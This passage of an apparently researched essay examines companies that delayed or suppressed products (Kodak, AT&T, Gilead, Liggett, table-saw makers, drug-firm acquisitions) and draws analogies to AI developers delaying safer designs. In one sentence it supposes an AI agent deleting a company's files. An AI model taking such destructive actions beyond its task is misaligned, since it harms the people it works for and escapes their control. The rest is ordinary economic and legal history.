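Kodak had less excuse for not selling a digital camera in 1989. By then, Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, had built a 1.2-megapixel camera with interchangeable lenses, image compression and memory cards. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* describes it as good enough to sell. Snopes quotes a 2015 *New York Times* report that Kodak's marketing department told Sasson it could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would reduce film sales. Snopes applies the remark to his prototypes in general, but it fits the 1989 camera much better than the 1975 one, which nobody could have sold. The report presumably rests on Sasson's memory 26 years later.

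Kodak's next steps support him. Its first digital camera on public sale, in 1991, cost about $20,000 and attached to a professional Nikon. Kodak aimed it at photojournalists and government surveillance rather than the families who bought most of its film. Kodak also designed and built the QuickTake 100, a consumer camera that Apple sold from 1994 under its own name. In WTOP's *Inventor of 1st digital camera* (2023), Sasson says Kodak did not claim the camera as its own because "we were still afraid of cannibalizing film". Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, remembers that its strategy was to grow digital products only where they were not "potentially parasitic to film".

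Fear of cannibalizing film sales therefore explains why Kodak waited in 1989 better than doubt about digital cameras does. The delay was fairly short, since Kodak had a professional model out about two years later and a consumer model, sold under another company's name, after about five. Competition limited how long Kodak could wait. Sony and Canon had been developing electronic cameras through the 1980s, and a small company, Dycam, released a digital camera in 1990.

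Fujifilm's history suggests that film profits did not make Kodak's decision inevitable. Fujifilm was one of only two companies that could seriously challenge Kodak in film, so it also had sales to lose, but it unveiled a digital camera in 1989, the year Kodak held back its own. However, Fujifilm was the challenger in many film markets and may have had less to protect.

### Did Kodak's managers see it coming?

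Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business until 2003, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that when he arrived in mid-1997, managers were constantly tracking how fast digital photography was replacing film. He says they avoided discussing it in public because shops might have given Kodak's film less shelf space, and outsiders mistook their silence for ignorance.

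By then Kodak was investing heavily in research on image sensors and in factories to make them. It invented the colour filter that almost every colour sensor uses. It also put its digital products in a separate division, much as Christensen advised established companies to do. The division won a leading share of the digital camera market, with more than 20% of US sales in 2004 by BGR's account.

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Shih's explanation is that digital cameras could never have earned what film did. To make colour film, Kodak laid down as many as 24 chemical layers on a sheet five feet wide, moving at 300 feet a minute, in the dark. Very few companies could do this, whereas a good engineer could buy all the parts for a digital camera. Hundreds of companies entered the market, margins fell, and then people began taking their pictures with phones. Film was also difficult to make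 on a smaller scale. Shih remembers one type whose annual sales no longer used up a single production batch.

Waybright disagrees with Shih in a comment on Shih's article, saying that Kodak wasted its chance in the years before Shih arrived. In 1990, Waybright was chief engineer of a digital system that made fantasy photographs for visitors to Epcot, a Disney park, and could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. By 1993, he thought it obvious that Kodak should open the system to people with home computers and build a picture-sharing service around it. Both men may be right, since Waybright left in the year Shih arrived. Kodak could have protected film until the mid-1990s and made a serious effort afterwards. Each man also has a reason to think well of the projects he worked on.

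If Shih is right about margins, the delay may have been good for Kodak's shareholders. He estimates that leaving film early would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profit. An incumbent that fully understood the replacement effect might have made the same choice in 1989, so Kodak's bankruptcy 23 years later does not prove the choice was a mistake. Nor does Fujifilm's survival, which Shih credits to a different decision, to use its skills in chemistry and coating to make other materials. Kodak had spun off its own chemicals business in 1994.

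### Bell's answering machine

In the 1930s, AT&T controlled most of the US telephone network and owned the telephones, which it rented to customers. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, began funding work on magnetic recording in 1930.

The idea was already old. In 1898 the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had patented a machine that recorded sound on steel wire and could take telephone messages. The wire ran at several feet a second and tended to jam, and the recordings were often impossible to understand. The company that sold the machine in the United States went bankrupt in 1915 after selling a few hundred, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000).

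Clarence Hickman, a Bell engineer, replaced the wire with thin steel tape and placed the magnetic poles directly opposite each other, so that they magnetized the tape through its thickness rather than along its length. Each moment of sound therefore took up less tape. Earlier machines needed six to ten feet of wire a second, while Hickman's needed 16 inches of tape a second for good sound and about eight for speech. Half an hour of good sound fitted on a coil nine inches across.

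By 1934, Bell Laboratories had an answering machine about six feet tall. For six months, people who called the laboratory heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. The machine worked, but AT&T's management decided not to develop it for sale.

The historian Mark Clark found the reasons in the company's archive and published them in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a legal study of suppressed technologies, summarizes his findings. Managers mainly feared that people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them. They thought businesspeople would stop negotiating by telephone, and that people would avoid using it to discuss anything illegal or immoral. Wiretapping was legal at the time, and customers already worried about privacy. AT&T also wanted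 to keep equipment it did not control off its lines, and knew that moving into new markets could attract antitrust investigators.

In 1930, four years before the trial of Hickman's machine, an AT&T executive wrote that the likely presence of a recorder "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Managers therefore held this belief before they had any experience to base it on.

Cannibalization is the closest of the four reasons, although answering machines could not replace telephones. AT&T expected them to reduce the number of calls people made. It was wrong, as people kept using their telephones long after answering machines became common. If AT&T had had competitors, it might have learned this sooner, because one of them would probably have tried selling the machine. AT&T met the demand for message-taking without that risk. From 1936, it let small businesses forward their calls to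 a switchboard where an operator wrote down messages, according to the website Recording History. The service was expensive but reliable.

### Where the retellings exaggerate

The best-known version of the story is Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an extract from his book on information monopolies. Wu writes that AT&T ordered Bell Laboratories to stop all research into magnetic storage, and that Hickman's work stayed hidden for more than sixty years until Clark came across his notebook.

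Much of the work was never secret. Hickman wrote about it in Bell Laboratories' magazine in 1933. His *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, published in another Bell journal in April 1937, gave a full technical description with diagrams and measurements. He did not mention the answering machine, so outsiders could have learned how to build the recorder but not that AT&T had tried it on a telephone line and then dropped it. Saunders and Levine describe an order to end commercial development, which is narrower than the order Wu describes.

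The decision also did not stop magnetic recording elsewhere. The German company AEG launched a tape recorder in Berlin in 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*, and Hickman listed articles about it in his paper. During the Second World War, the US government paid two American organizations to develop recorders for the military, which created a market after the war. Wu gives more of the credit to imported German technology, which also came from outside AT&T.

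Seventeen years is a fairer measure of the delay than sixty, but it is still a rough one. The answering machine that AT&T introduced in 1951 used two phonograph turntables, so it was not a late release of Hickman's design. High prices also kept answering machines rare. The best ones still cost $800 to $900 in the early 1970s, and sales took off only in the 1980s, when the average price fell below $100. Without AT&T's decision, businesses might have had answering machines much earlier, but most households probably would not.

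### Control over what customers could attach

Unlike Kodak, AT&T could stop other companies from selling to its customers. From 1899, some of its contracts barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to their telephones, and from 1913 the same rule appeared in its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators. The rule covered any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and customers who broke it could lose their service. For years, it kept other companies' answering machines off the network, so an inventor with a better recorder than Hickman's would have had almost nobody to sell it to.

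The first company to successfully challenge the rule sold the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not hear the speaker. About 40,000 were in use in early 1950, or one for roughly every 880 Bell telephones. AT&T told shops and customers that the tariff did not allow the device, and some distributors stopped selling it.

Hush-A-Phone, a small company, complained about AT&T to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, in December 1948. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that many retellings get this backwards and say AT&T sued Hush-A-Phone. The FCC heard final arguments in 1951 and ruled for AT&T four years later. It accepted that the cup did no damage to the network, but objected that the person at the other end heard a quieter, slightly distorted voice.

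In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit reversed this ruling. The court noted that a customer could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the call would notice. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T gave up as little as it could. It continued to ban all devices with an electrical connection to its lines, and it required proof that other devices were harmless. The ban remained in force after the 1956 antitrust settlement, in which AT&T agreed to license its patents.

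The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan whose Carterfone linked telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator laid the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the telephone and the radio without being wired to the telephone line. Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers that they could be penalized for using them. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the courts sent the tariff question to the FCC.

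AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that AT&T could ban harmful devices and set technical standards for the rest, but could not ban "harmless as well as harmful devices." If AT&T improved the network, it could revise the standards, and manufacturers would be responsible for meeting them. The FCC struck down the rule for all such devices, not just Carter's.

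The FCC had eagerly accepted the same arguments from AT&T in the 1940s and 1950s. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, they no longer appealed to Bernard Strassburg, a senior FCC official studying how computers would use the network, and he insisted that AT&T explain exactly how a device would damage the network.

Even then, the argument about harm continued. AT&T's new tariffs still reserved dialling equipment for itself, and into the 1970s telephone companies required customers to use an expensive coupling device with many answering machines. In 1973, state regulators who had studied 1,523 faults concluded that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. History of Computer Communications recounts that the FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' equipment.

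None of the four reasons explains AT&T's treatment of the Hush-A-Phone well. AT&T sold no cup of its own, although it offered switches that cut out background noise. It wanted to decide what went on its network, and its rule effectively suppressed devices without anyone at AT&T having to judge whether they worked. The court ruled nearly eight years after the complaint, and the general ban lasted until a regulator removed it in 1968.

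Kodak is the closer comparison for AI in most respects. A start-up can sell a safer design without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, just as Sony could sell cameras without permission from Kodak, so one developer's delay protects its sales only until someone else offers the product. Bell is relevant where a product depends on access to a developer's own system. To sell a tool for inspecting Claude's internal workings, a company would need Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic could refuse on security grounds. The refusal might be justified, and Strassburg's demand that the owner explain precisely what harm it expects would be a reasonable way to find out.

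### What famous cases leave out

AT&T's memos and Sasson's recollections are good evidence that managers sometimes hold back a working product to protect an old one, but not of how often this happens. Saunders and Levine found about forty documented instances of possible suppression and studied twenty closely to try to work out what made it more likely. They expected suppression to affect mainly radical inventions, but found examples of every kind. They also suspected that it was more common in markets with few firms, but lacked the data to confirm this. They eventually gave up trying to predict suppression. More cases of it would not have helped much, because they had no comparable set of inventions that incumbents had chosen to sell. They also did not check whether the technologies they studied were any better than what was already on the market.

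The cases people remember are also an odd selection. Sasson's camera became widely known only after he won a Kodak award in 2001, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Kodak Prototype (1975)*. By then it was clear that digital photography would win. He was supposed to destroy the camera when the project ended, but kept it because he thought it was too cool to throw away. If digital photography had failed, hardly anyone would care that Kodak had turned it down.

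Suppose 100 incumbents each shelve an invention that threatens their main product, and 95 of the inventions would have failed anyway. Historians will write about the other five. Their readers will conclude that incumbents are foolish to shelve inventions, even though 95 of the 100 were right to do so.

The selection can also hide real suppression. A company that suppresses a good design may keep prospering, so no famous collapse prompts anyone to search its files. Clark's article appeared 59 years after callers left messages on Hickman's machine, and he could write it only because AT&T had kept the paperwork.

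## When the product held back was the safer one: HIV drugs, cigarettes and table saws

Kodak's and AT&T's customers mostly lost convenience when a product came late. In three other cases, the product that came late or not at all seemed likely to prevent injuries. All three led to lawsuits, which made internal documents and sworn testimony public. Much of this evidence is one-sided because the people who presented it were trying to win their cases.

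### Gilead's two HIV drugs

In 1991 the drug company Gilead Sciences obtained exclusive rights to HIV medicines based on a compound called tenofovir. Tenofovir doesn't work when swallowed, and when injected it quickly damages the kidneys. Gilead therefore developed altered forms that patients could take as pills. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first, tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF), in October 2001. TDF and related drugs became a mainstay of HIV treatment, but TDF can harm the kidneys and bones.

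Gilead had already made a second form, tenofovir alafenamide fumarate (TAF), as a possible backup. According to the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Gilead applied to test TAF in people in November 2001, a month after TDF's approval. It then ran a 14-day trial with 30 patients, 20 on TAF and 10 on TDF. In 2004 it announced that it had stopped work on TAF because the drug did not seem different enough from TDF in safety, tolerability or effectiveness.

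Gilead resumed work on TAF in 2010, began its first large trial in 2013 and won FDA approval in November 2015. Its patent on TDF expired in 2017.

About 24,000 people who had taken TDF sued. Their lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Answering Brief on the Merits* (Graham, Kershaw, Jenner and colleagues, 2024) that Gilead knew by 2004 that TAF was as effective as TDF and safer. TAF needed only about a tenth as much tenofovir, so far less passed through the kidneys. Gilead had drawn up a schedule for selling TAF in 2006, but warned in internal documents that TAF would "cannibalize" TDF. The lawyers say Gilead therefore waited until TDF's patent was about to run out.

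Waiting could have been profitable because the replacement effect weakens as a patent nears its end. While Gilead was the only seller of TDF, a patient who switched to TAF added little to its revenue. Once other companies could sell cheap copies of TDF, Gilead stood to lose that patient, so a switch to TAF was worth nearly the full price of the drug.

### What Gilead knew in 2004

Gilead's *Petitioner's Reply Brief on the Merits* disputes the claims about what the company knew and why it acted. By 2004, only 20 people had taken TAF, for two weeks each, in a trial that found a "similar" safety profile for the two drugs. The encouraging results came from work on rats, dogs and blood plasma, and other studies had raised the possibility that TAF was less safe. Gilead adds that the patients' own experts conceded the company did not know in 2004 that TAF was safer.

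Gilead also reads the documents about cannibalization differently. It says it had planned to let TAF take TDF's sales if TAF proved better, because a better drug would also attract new patients. It expected this to bring in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. A drug that was no better would only take TDF's sales. Gilead says it restarted work on TAF because people with HIV were living long enough for bone loss and declining kidney function to become a concern.

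Each side accuses the other of distorting the record, and Gilead is right on at least one point. The patients' lawyers quoted a finding that people on TAF had significantly smaller changes in some laboratory measures of safety, and attributed it to the two-week trial. Gilead points out that the finding came from a study that did not begin until 2011. It therefore supports the claim that TAF was safer but doesn't show that Gilead knew this in 2004.

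The two-week trial is weak evidence either way, since damage to bones and kidneys can take years to appear. Gilead could find out only by paying for larger trials, and the replacement effect may have influenced its decision whether to run them even if its doubts were honest. Gilead estimated that further trials and approval would cost about $100 million. If a clearly better drug would bring in an extra $1 billion and any other result nothing, the trials were worth running only with a better than 10% chance of success, or 20% if half the extra revenue was profit. A company that owned TAF but not TDF would have counted all of TAF's sales as a gain, so it would have accepted a much lower chance of success.

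Later sales don't show why Gilead stopped developing TAF. Its TDF revenue peaked at $10.7 billion in 2016 and then fell every year, while drugs containing TAF brought in $53.7 billion by the end of 2021. These figures fit a plan to move patients to TAF before the TDF patent expired, but any successful replacement would have produced much the same pattern. The case ended before trial, so no jury ruled on Gilead's reasons.

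### Why the court found no duty to innovate

The patients argued that Gilead owed its customers reasonable care in deciding when to bring out TAF. Critics called this a "duty to innovate," a name the patients' lawyers rejected because Gilead had already invented TAF and, in their view, was withholding it. The patients did not claim that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have stopped selling it, and they accepted that some doctors and patients prefer it.

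A trial judge and an appeal court both allowed the negligence claim to go ahead, but the California Supreme Court ended it on 3 August 2026 by six votes to one. California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, but in earlier cases against manufacturers the court had required proof of a defective product. The majority doubted that manufacturers had a wider duty but left the question open. It assumed for the sake of argument that they did, then made an exception for drug companies deciding whether and when to sell an alternative drug.

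The majority based the exception partly on foreseeability, reasoning that a company can't foresee that delaying a drug will injure people if it can't yet know the drug is safer. By the FDA's figures, only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials go on to large ones, and 25% to 30% of those move past the large trials. Even then, the FDA might refuse approval, or a doctor might still prescribe the old drug. TAF presumably had a better chance than average, since it delivered the same active compound as an already approved drug, but its success was far from certain.

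The majority also thought the burden was too heavy. A company whose drug did well in a small trial would have to pay for large trials or risk a lawsuit. It might stop testing backup drugs, or keep a useful drug off the market until it had tested every alternative. It might also spend money on small improvements to existing drugs instead of on diseases with no treatment. The majority noted that no court anywhere had found a company liable on this theory.

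Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, thought a jury should decide what Gilead knew. Evans reasoned that juries weigh difficult scientific evidence in cases about asbestos and medical treatment, and that a company with a good reason for delay could explain it to them. Evans was not persuaded that competition gave drug companies enough reason to release safer products, because Gilead held exclusive rights to both drugs. Drug companies sometimes buy a rival's project to end it, but Gilead could end its own. Evans also cited an internal estimate that finishing the work on TAF would cost $82 million, when Gilead had more than $700 million in cash and securities.

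Either rule gives companies a reason to avoid learning more about their drugs. The patients' lawyers objected that if liability began only after a large trial, a company could avoid it by postponing the trial. The majority feared that companies would avoid small trials if those were enough to trigger liability. Neither side had good evidence of how much companies would change their behaviour. Evans cited a RAND study which found that lawsuits over drugs seem to have substantial benefits and costs, but did not establish which were larger.

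### What the ruling leaves open

The majority stressed that TAF had not been through large trials or won approval when Gilead stopped work on it. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that filed a brief on Gilead's side, says in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that a company that delayed a drug after successful large trials would be in a different position. Evans feared that the majority's reasoning would protect that company too. The firm thinks a claim against such a company would probably fail in California. Most of the majority's objections would still apply, and four justices wrote or joined opinions sympathetic to requiring a defect in every case.

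The court also declined to decide whether makers of other products have a duty to sell safer alternatives, but it warned that the patients' theory could make a carmaker liable for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner. Companies including General Motors, Toyota, Uber and Lyft joined briefs supporting Gilead, so other industries evidently thought the ruling might affect them.

Older claims, such as fraud and negligent design, are still available. An injured person can still use a safer alternative as evidence that the product on sale was badly designed. This is easier outside medicine, because California holds makers of most products strictly liable for design defects, while a patient has to prove that a drug company was negligent. Under one test for a defect, courts weigh the danger of a design against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer one. If a court treated an AI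 agent as a product, it could apply that test to a developer with a workable safer design. Gilead avoided the test because the patients conceded that TDF was not defective.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette

The Liggett Group, a struggling US tobacco company, spent at least twelve years and $15 million on a cigarette known inside the company as the XA. SourceWatch's *Project XA* reports that Liggett added a palladium compound to the tobacco, which made it burn more completely and left fewer harmful substances in the smoke. Animal tests suggested that the smoke caused fewer tumours, and by 1978 Liggett had stocked palladium for commercial production, according to SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette*. Liggett abandoned the project in about 1979.

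James Mold, Liggett's former assistant research director, later testified in a lawsuit over a smoker's death. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* quotes him as saying managers felt the new cigarette "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes." He also said Liggett had forbidden him to publish his research. A Liggett executive likewise wrote, "Any domestic activity will increase risk of cancer litigation on existing products."

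In the law-review article *Pure Smoke*, Givelber (2005) concludes that Liggett cancelled the cigarette because it feared lawsuits and was under pressure from competitors. The evidence that it feared lawsuits is stronger, because Mold's testimony and the executive's words agree. The evidence of pressure comes largely from Lawrence Meyer, a former outside lawyer for Liggett, who testified for Washington state in its case against the tobacco industry. Meyer said that Liggett's general counsel, Joseph Greer, had told him about a warning from a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company. Greer died in 1985, so he could not confirm this. *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, says that Meyer sometimes seemed unsure about using the word "threat". The cigarette companies denied suppressing safer products.

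Cannibalization explains this case poorly. Liggett's business was shrinking, and Media Awareness Project's *Did Tobacco Firms Squelch 'Safe' Cigarette?* reports that the company had once seen the XA as its salvation. A small company that could take customers from larger ones should have been eager to sell the XA. But Liggett had been selling ordinary cigarettes for decades, and the people who had smoked them could sue.

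Suppose a cigarette company expects to earn $50 million from a safer cigarette, but launching it would add two percentage points to the chance that past customers win $5 billion from the company in lawsuits. The expected cost of those lawsuits is $100 million, so the company does better to shelve the safer cigarette. A new company that has never sold a cigarette has no past customers, so it would go ahead.

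The launch could also increase the legal risk for every other cigarette company, and the largest would have the most to lose. According to the court filing that outlined Meyer's testimony, other companies feared "infinite liability" because a safe cigarette would imply that all the rest were unsafe (Media Awareness Project, *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*). They therefore had a shared interest in nobody launching one, whereas rivals usually push each other to bring out new products.

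US evidence law now reduces this problem. In federal courts, an injured person generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. But they can use it to show that a safer version was feasible if the company denies that, and the rule doesn't cover people injured after the improvement.

Gilead's case has the same problem. In 2011 its president reportedly told investors that TAF would be a "kinder, gentler" version of TDF, and the patients' lawyers quoted this against the company. If Gilead had abandoned TAF for good, it would never have proved that the drug worked, and the patients would have had a much weaker case.

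### The table-saw brake

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 2017, US emergency departments treated about 26,500 people for blade injuries, about 2,800 of them for amputations. These estimates come from *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household products.

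In 1999 the inventors behind SawStop, a small company, devised a system that detects contact with flesh and stops a saw's blade almost at once. SawStop began showing a prototype to Black & Decker, Emerson Electric and other manufacturers in August 2000, and asked for a royalty of 8% of each saw's wholesale price. According to JD Supra, several were intrigued, but some worried about the brake's cost and reliability. The major manufacturers did not adopt the system, and SawStop began making saws itself.

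For saw manufacturers, the brake was closer to an alignment tax than to a competing product like TAF, which took sales from TDF. The same people would buy the same kind of saw with an extra part in it. The royalty on the cheapest saw CPSC found on sale in 2023, priced at $129, would have been less than about $10, but manufacturers would also have had to pay for the brake and a redesign. CPSC estimated that a redesign would cost $100,000 to $700,000 per model, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023). At the top of that range, the redesign would cost $7 per saw for a company that sold 100,000 and $140 per saw for one that sold 5,000.

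In 2014 SawStop sued about two dozen manufacturers and related companies, alleging that the major ones had agreed to boycott its technology and had manipulated private safety standards. In 2015 a federal appeal court dismissed the claim about standards but let the boycott claim continue, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). The same court ended the case three years later without deciding whether there had been a boycott, because SawStop had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018).

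SawStop's founders also petitioned CPSC in April 2003 to require this kind of protection on all table saws. CPSC did not begin making a rule until 2011, published a proposal in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would require a saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe standing in for a finger approached the blade at one metre a second. CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with benefits exceeding costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

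The manufacturers' main alternative was to add a better guard around the blade, which a voluntary standard had required on new saws since 2010. CPSC found no fall in injuries up to 2021, but the guards may still have helped, since old saws stay in use for many years. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 had suggested that saws with the new guards might be less dangerous than older ones.

The rule drew serious objections. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the US government, warned that it would drive most or all small saw manufacturers out of the market. SawStop had requested the rule and stood to gain from it, because the company owned important patents. SawStop had complained about being kept out of the market itself, but when the German company Bosch brought out a saw with its own injury-reducing system, SawStop filed a complaint with the US International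 Trade Commission. In January 2017 the commission banned Bosch from importing and selling the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents.

CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule and several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) cites unnecessary costs, less choice for consumers and weaker competition. It covers all the rules together and gives no new estimate of saw injuries. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), and CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to try again. US law still does not require the brake, more than 22 years after SawStop's petition.

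### How far the cases apply to AI

The three products differ most in how easily anyone could tell that they were safer.

| | TAF | Palladium cigarette | Table-saw brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain was the safety gain? | Uncertain in 2004, clearer after later trials | Suggested by animal tests | Measurable in a workshop |
| Who could see it? | Mainly Gilead, which had the data | Liggett's researchers | Anyone who watched a test |
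| Could an outsider sell it? | No, because Gilead had exclusive rights | Perhaps, but established companies feared lawsuits over old sales | Yes, and SawStop did |

Many proposed AI designs are closer to TAF in 2004 than to the brake. Researchers can show that a small system is easier to understand or control, but not that a large one would cause fewer rare disasters. A developer that declines to build the design at full scale can therefore truthfully say it does not know whether the design is safer. The court's reasoning about foreseeability would partly apply, although a US developer does not normally need a regulator's approval to release a model. It could sell the design as soon as its own tests were finished, which removes one uncertain step between its decision and any harm.

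Liggett's problem may be milder for AI developers, at least for now. Cigarettes can cause cancer decades after someone starts smoking, so Liggett had a great many past customers who might still sue. An AI agent that deletes a company's files does its damage immediately, and developers replace their models within months. A developer that had sold the same basic design for ten years, or whose systems had already caused a disaster, would risk more by calling a new design safer.

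A safer AI design that researchers have published is most like the table-saw brake, because a start-up could sell it. SawStop sold the brake to customers who were protecting their own fingers, but national injury figures still showed no improvement by 2021. An AI start-up might find it harder to win customers than SawStop did, because much of the benefit of a safer agent could go to people who never bought one.

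## Statistics and laboratory experiments on many firms

Famous cases such as Kodak's cannot show how often firms hold products back. To estimate that, researchers need to compare many similar decisions, most of them unremarkable, between firms that had a product to protect and firms that didn't. The best evidence of this kind covers drugs and hard-disk drives.

### What happens to a drug project when a competitor buys it

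The US drug company Questcor was the only seller of a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor but did not develop it. This looked like a killer acquisition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, described it as thwarting a challenge to a monopoly.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines how common such purchases are by following 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. A commercial database recorded signs of activity on each project, such as a new patent application or trial registration, regardless of who owned it. The researchers could therefore compare activity on the same drug before and after another company bought the firm that had started it, which happened to 22% of the projects.

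They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition in the same way. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2020), a set of slides on the research, illustrates this with six ways of treating high blood pressure. Two calcium channel blockers would overlap, but a calcium channel blocker and a diuretic would not, since a doctor may prescribe both to the same patient. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped in this way.

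Cunningham and colleagues measured how much a drug project's yearly chance of showing any activity changed after a purchase, and whether it changed more when the buyer had an overlapping drug. A count of abandoned projects would prove little, because most drug projects fail and new owners often drop them. Comparing buyers with and without an overlapping drug removes the effects common to all purchases. The researchers also compared drugs of the same age, for the same condition and with the same mechanism, and allowed for lasting differences between projects.

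In an average year, 19.9% of drug projects showed some activity. After a purchase, the adjusted rate was 17.5% if the buyer had no overlapping drug and 13.4% if it had one, which is 23.4% lower. About 86% of overlapping projects showed no further activity after the purchase, compared with 71% of the others. Among projects that continued, overlap made no significant difference to the pace. Most of the difference in activity therefore came from buyers ending projects at once, whereas Kodak had delayed one.

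### Testing other explanations

The evidence counts against two legitimate reasons a buyer might have to stop work on a drug that resembles one of its own. If buyers were purchasing several projects and keeping only the best, the fall in development should have been smaller when the purchased company had just one drug, but it was larger. Buyers also don't seem to have been buying failing companies cheaply, since overlapping projects were not slowing down before the sale and buyers paid no less for them.

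Cunningham and colleagues examined whether buyers wanted the technology or the staff. They compared the chemical structure of purchased drugs with that of drugs the buyer began afterwards and found no sign that the buyer was reusing the chemistry. Only 22% of the purchased companies' inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did filed about 30% fewer patents than before.

The researchers divided markets by the number of competing drugs already on sale, at the median of two. Where competition was weak, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to show activity than other purchased projects, but there was no significant difference where competition was stronger. The replacement effect predicts this pattern, because a firm with many competitors has little profit to protect. The drop in activity was also smaller when the buyer's own patent had less than five years to run, though that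 result comes from a small sample and disappears in one version of the calculation.

Companies also seem to have avoided antitrust review of some of these purchases. US law requires firms to report a planned purchase to the antitrust authorities only if its value exceeds a threshold. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below that threshold, while other purchases did not. Companies eventually launched 1.8% of the drugs from deals up to 5% below the threshold, compared with 9.1% from deals up to 5% above it. Since drugs bought for slightly less might simply be slightly worse, the researchers repeated the comparison around an arbitrary lower value and found no significant difference there.

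### How common killer acquisitions are

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions. They inferred this from average rates of project activity, without identifying individual deals. For the lower figure, they assumed that buyers always ended the project in some overlapping purchases, and that the rest had the same 17.5% yearly chance of activity as other purchased projects. The average for all overlapping purchases was 13.4%, which implies that 23.4% of them were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of all purchases, which gives 5.3%. The higher figure assumes that the remaining overlapping purchases would have matched the 19.9% rate for projects that nobody bought.

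The researchers call this a lower bound, partly because a buyer that meant to end a project might still do a little work on it first. That is right if the motive explains the whole gap, but the true share is smaller if buyers stopped some overlapping projects for ordinary reasons that the tests missed. A separate calculation, based on projects that never showed activity again, gives at least 29 killer acquisitions a year, or about 3.4%.

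Even on the highest estimate, fewer than one in ten purchases were killer acquisitions, although the industry is well suited to them because a patent lets the buyer stop anyone else from developing the same drug. A large company's purchase of a small one is therefore weak evidence that it intends to stop developing the product. The evidence is much stronger if the buyer already sells a close substitute, because about a quarter to a third of those purchases were killer acquisitions on the same assumptions.

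A small share can still matter. The researchers estimate that about 13 more projects would have stayed in development each year, an increase of 4.3%, if overlapping projects had continued at the same rate as projects nobody bought. Few of the 13 would have reached patients, but one might have been much better than the drugs on sale.

### Objections from economic consultants

Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* objects to how the study defines overlap. Two antidepressants can compete for the same patients even if they work differently, and two drugs that work the same way may not compete if one is a pill and the other an injection. Such errors probably blur the comparison more than they create a false effect. The consultancy adds that a patent application or a new trial is a long way from a drug on the market. A buyer that knows the field may recognize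 and stop a hopeless drug sooner, and still bring as many good ones to patients.

That is a serious alternative, and the test on companies with a single drug does not rule it out. But a buyer's scientific knowledge should be equally useful however much competition there is, and the effect appeared only where competition was weak. Better knowledge also would not explain why overlapping deals clustered below the reporting threshold. Economists Incorporated itself regards the evidence as "strong suggestive, but not definitive", which seems fair.

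More recent work by another consultancy, Cornerstone Research, points the other way. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether drugs were launched in the United States. Drugs whose original owner had been bought were more likely to reach the market than other drugs. Drugs from small companies also did better when the buyer was large than when it was small. Large companies can pay for late-stage trials, which cost an average of $255 million each in 2013 dollars, and they know how to get a drug approved.

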